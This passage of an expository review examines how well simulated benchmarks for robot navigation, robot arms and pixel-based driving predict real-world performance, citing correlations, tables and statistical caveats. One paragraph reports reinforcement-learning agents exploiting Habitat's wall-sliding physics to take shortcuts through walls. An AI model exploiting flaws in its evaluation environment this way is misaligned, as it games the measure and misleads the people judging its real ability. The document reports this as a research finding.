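An agent that drives well may score highly on both simulated and real tracks, whatever their colours, so agreement between the two scores isn't yet evidence about robustness. To show that a colour test adds information, researchers would have to compare how far each agent's score drops. Agents whose scores drop more than others' when the simulated grass changes should also show larger drops when the real surroundings change.

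### Robot navigation

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine agents in a laboratory room and in a simulated copy of it. The agents had been trained by reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, and had never encountered this room. Each had to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. The researchers set up cardboard obstacles in three arrangements and scanned each with a 3D camera, so the real and simulated rooms had nearly the same layout and appearance. Every agent made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the simulated one. The real runs took about 40 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

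The simulator used the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, with some adjustments to match the robot's size, camera and movements. The linear correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. For SPL, which also accounts for route length, the correlation was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in a different order on the robot than in the simulator.

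One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall slid along it, as a player does in many video games, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Agents had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts that seemed to pass through solid walls. This is the same kind of exploitation as in the learned TakeCover game, where the agent made fireballs vanish, but in a hand-built simulator.

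Kadian and colleagues then searched for better settings. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the agents as they were. The best correlation came with sliding off and no movement error. It rose to 0.84 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5. These are the SPL scores of four of the nine agents:

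| Agent's input and training | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera, trained without sliding | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour images, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The depth-camera agent in the first row was the best of the nine on the robot and had the highest score in both simulators. It led by 0.06 with sliding off, but with sliding on it led two others by only 0.01, a margin a researcher would hardly have trusted.

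The improved correlations are probably somewhat inflated, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents and the same room on which they report the result. Testing new agents in another room would show how much of the improvement remains. The best setting also included no movement error, even though real robots make such errors, so the model of those errors may have been wrong. Small flaws in the copy also mattered, since removing 5% of the triangles that made up the scanned room lowered the correlation by 23%.

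### Robot arms in SIMPLER

Kadian and colleagues' agents had trained in simulation, whereas Li, Hsu and colleagues' robot-arm policies had learned from real recordings. Li, Hsu and colleagues built a set of simulated environments, SIMPLER, only to test these policies. They aimed to make the environments realistic enough to rank the policies correctly, without copying each workplace exactly.

To make the simulation match the real setup, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and tuned the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints until the simulated arm followed the real one. They put a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm. Because the real arm's colour changed as it moved through the light, they averaged results over four versions of its colour.

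Another approach, based on domain randomisation, varied the appearance of the scene heavily and averaged over the variants. The next table compares both approaches with a policy's error in predicting recorded actions, a common shortcut that needs no simulator. It covers six policies on one type of robot.

| Measure | Method | Pick up a can | Move objects together | Open or close a drawer | Average |
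|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear correlation | Matched appearance | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| Linear correlation | Randomised appearance | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.778 |
| Linear correlation | Prediction error | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| MMRV (lower is better) | Matched appearance | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| MMRV (lower is better) | Randomised appearance | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.235 | 0.143 |
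| MMRV (lower is better) | Prediction error | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.306 | 0.375 |

Three of the six policies are the same model, RT-1, at different stages of training. The earliest version does badly in both simulation and reality, so it could raise the linear correlation as agent E does in the invented example. The low MMRV is more convincing, because it means that policies the simulation ranked in the wrong order had similar real scores.

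Making only part of the scene realistic didn't help. In a smaller comparison with three policies, the MMRV on the drawer tasks was 0.087 without visual matching and 0.050 with full matching. It rose to 0.142 with a real background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched arm. Li, Hsu and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the scene disturb the policies.

They also tested robustness directly, which makes their study especially relevant to the colour and texture tests in games. They tested two versions of RT-1, one trained with altered images and one without, while changing the background, lighting, table texture and camera position, and adding objects to the table. In both simulation and reality, new camera positions and table textures lowered success the most, while lighting and extra objects had little effect. Table tops in new plain colours lowered success by 2% in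 simulation and 4% in reality, and patterned ones lowered it by 24% and 25%.

In one case, the researchers tested in simulation first. The policy Octo-Base failed every time with the simulator's original arm texture but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the matched textures. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive policy. The test covered only two policies, but a visual weakness found in simulation reappeared on a real robot, which is what the CarRacing tests would need to show.

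### Later comparisons with more recent policies

Two other studies report similarly high correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) compares four types of policy on three tasks, at several levels of scene change, and finds a linear correlation of 0.91. Its data include the same policies at different levels, so part of this agreement may only mean that harder levels are harder both in simulation and in reality. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real attempts, and reports a linear correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. For opening and closing things, which had fewer real attempts, the correlations were also positive but less certain.

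A third study, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), reports less favourable results. It compares three simulators using the same five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. It uses nine matched tabletop tasks and four kinds of change: vision (such as blur and lighting), object layout, instruction wording, and the objects themselves. The table gives rank correlations with the real robot.

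| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER's average linear correlation in this study is 0.40, compared with 0.924 in 2024. The policies, the tasks and the robot had all changed, so this isn't a failed replication. But it suggests that a high correlation found with one set of policies and tasks won't necessarily hold when researchers use the simulator for something else.

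The individual correlations are uncertain. Each policy made five real attempts at each of the nine tasks under each kind of change, so each success rate is based on 45 attempts. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its success rate is about 7 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two policies of similar ability. With only five policies, the vision correlations of 0.60 and 0.70 could also be due to chance.

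The study also measures which changes hurt most. For each policy it calculates

sensitivity = (best success − success under this change) / (best success − worst success),

where best and worst refer to that policy's results under the different kinds of change. If a policy succeeds in 80% of attempts with altered vision, 70% with new wording, 50% with a new layout and 40% with new objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. On the real robot, the averages were 0.01 for vision, 0.24 for wording, 0.68 for layout and 1 for new objects. REALM was the only simulator that reproduced this order.

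The visual changes, which were the closest to the colour tests in CarRacing, did the least harm on the real robot. They could still harm a CarRacing agent, because VLA policies train on large and varied data, while CarRacing agents usually train on one green track. But someone who chose among these VLA policies by their resistance to blur and unusual light would have tested them on the changes that harmed them least.

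Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised its average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. A policy that fails in a simulator may be struggling with the simulator's own graphics and physics, and a little practice there removes some of that difficulty. Too much practice can fit the policy to fixed movements and hide how it copes with change. As with the navigation robot, the comparison included no separate set of policies to confirm the gain. The researchers had also picked REALM for this experiment because it agreed best with the real results.

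### Driving from pixels

Some driving research uses harder visual tests than CarRacing, but the studies below trained agents in one version of a simulator and tested them in another. *RL-ViGen* uses CARLA, a realistic driving simulator with a view from the car. Agents train in one fixed setting, then drive in other weather at three levels of difficulty, with different rain, road wetness and light. In a separate test, they train on highways, then drive on narrow roads, on roundabouts and through tunnels. All the algorithms did badly on the new roads.

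The best algorithm depended on the task. A method that removes random parts of an image's frequency spectrum did best in the driving weather test. One with an encoder pretrained on photographs did best at indoor navigation. A third, which focuses on the pixels that matter most to its decisions, did best with large camera changes in a robot-hand task, but did worse in driving, where the car it controls isn't visible in the image. If rankings change this much between simulated tasks, a ranking from CarRacing is weak evidence of how methods would rank on a real car.

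In RL-ViGen's weather test, an algorithm called DrQ also generalised to some extent, but the researchers suspect that it had come to choose much the same actions whatever the image. If so, rain had little effect because the agent barely used its camera, and such robustness may not be worth having. The researchers list the lack of real-world tests as a limitation and propose real tasks as future work.

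Li, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, also use CARLA. They train agents in one weather condition and test them in six others on the same road. Their method works on the feature maps inside the encoder, the grids of numbers that its layers compute from an image. During training, it replaces the average and spread of the numbers in a feature map X with those from a random crop of the corresponding map Y for another image:

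X′ = σ_crop(Y) × (X − μ_X) / σ_X + μ_crop(Y),

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. This changes overall properties such as contrast but keeps the pattern, so the policy has to rely on the pattern. A second step, which stays active in testing, learns how much to rescale the average and spread.

The reward is the metres of progress along the highway minus penalties for collisions and steering, so an agent must travel at least 249 metres to get a return of 249. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

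| Method | Trained at sunset on a wet road: training | The six other weathers | Trained at noon in heavy rain: training | The six other weathers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, the base algorithm | 249 | 76 | 249 | 18 |
| DrQ-v2 with normalisation | 225 | 230 | 225 | 206 |
| SVEA with random filters | 221 | 153 | 243 | 81 |
| SVEA with overlaid photographs | 173 | 109 | 204 | 61 |

Averaged over the two training conditions, normalisation raised the test return from 19% to 97% of the training return. (The paper's summary gives 14% for the base algorithm, which doesn't match its own table.)

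Rain can also change how the car handles, so this isn't a purely visual test. The separate scores still suggest that vision was the main problem. The base agent trained at sunset scored 145 at noon in heavy rain, but only 2 at noon on a merely wet road. If slippery roads had caused the failures, the agent should have scored lower in heavy rain.

Li, Lyu and colleagues tested their method on other benchmarks, and the benefit varied greatly. In the Procgen shooter StarPilot, normalisation raised the score on new levels only from 27.8 to 28.5, a difference well within the error. StarPilot's new levels and CARLA's new weather evidently test different things, and a researcher with only the StarPilot result would have had little reason to try the method on a car.

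*State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (Liu and Cao, 2025) tests transfer between two versions of a racing track that have the same shape, car and physics but look completely different. It uses the Berkeley Autonomous Racing Car simulator (BARC), which is based on CARLA. The agent learns by imitating an expert driver in the first version. It also receives a small set of images from the second version, each with the car's position and motion but no expert actions. Training adjusts the encoder until a second network, given the car's state and the encoder's output, can no longer distinguish which version an image came from. With 256 images from the second version, the agent drove about as far there as one that had trained there with the expert.

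Liu and Cao trained 20 agents in different visual settings until each imitated the expert almost perfectly, then estimated how much each agent's codes differed between its training setting and a new one. The estimate correlated strongly with how well the agents drove in the new setting. A measure like this could help predict failures before the car drives somewhere new, but it needs some images from the new place, so it isn't zero-shot in Kirk and colleagues' sense. Liu and Cao have also shown the correlation only for settings with identical dynamics, and they leave differences in dynamics to future work.

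Kadian and colleagues cite 2018 work by Müller and others that moved driving policies from simulated to real remote-controlled cars by separating perception from control. This shows that one method can transfer. To find out whether a benchmark predicts successful transfer, researchers would also have to test agents that scored badly on the benchmark in the real car.

### What a failed or passed test is worth

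The small tests can reveal defects even if they aren't realistic. When vertical bars at the edges of the screen ruin the World Models agent's driving, its policy must depend on parts of the image that the task doesn't require, which is a defect wherever the agent drives. Because only the bars changed, a developer can identify what caused the failure, which they couldn't do from a crash in the rain. They can then change the encoder or the training images and repeat the test in minutes.

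The argument is sound for agents that fail, but people mostly use benchmark tables to pick the best agents. An agent that passes has coped only with the changes its testers thought of. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suit attention-based agents, and KAGE-Bench includes extreme filter settings that few cameras would ever produce. RL-ViGen's researchers add that methods may overfit the benchmarks when everyone reports the same few. They object to Procgen in particular because its cartoon images and simple controls are far from real scenes.

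The simulators also leave out most of what makes a physical machine difficult to control. ViZDoom can wait for the agent's decision at each step, but a real car keeps moving while its software decides. On Kadian and colleagues' robot, the same sequence of commands could end in very different places. Position estimates from its wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres on average, so the researchers replaced its gripper with a laser scanner, which cut the error to 7 centimetres. None of the six changes to CarRacing and TakeCover introduces problems like these.

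In image classification, a field with far more data, Taori and colleagues (2020) found that classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise, predicted little about their robustness to natural differences between collections of photographs. A classifier can learn to ignore artificial noise and still fail on photographs taken in a different way. By analogy, an agent that ignores a red blob on the screen may have learned nothing that helps it in fog.

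The robot-arm results partly conflict with this. In SIMPLER, simulated table textures predicted the effect of real ones within a few percentage points, probably because the simulated change imitated the real one in a scene that already matched the camera's view. Added noise doesn't imitate a new collection of photographs in this way. If so, a test predicts best for the change it reproduces. Recoloured grass in CarRacing might then predict how a toy car copes with a differently coloured floor, but there is no good reason to expect it to predict behaviour in rain. The later comparison of three simulators is consistent with this caution, since VLA-Arena's visual changes had no correlation with the real ranking.

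Researchers could test the narrower claim for CarRacing with a real toy car on an indoor track, using an overhead camera to give the agent almost the same view as in the game. They could choose ten agents that lose different amounts of performance when the simulated track is recoloured, run each on the usual floor and on a recoloured one, and compare the real losses with the simulated ones. With ten agents, a linear correlation between the two would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Kadian and colleagues needed about 40 hours of robot time to test nine agents under one set of conditions, so testing on two floors would take roughly twice as long at the same pace.
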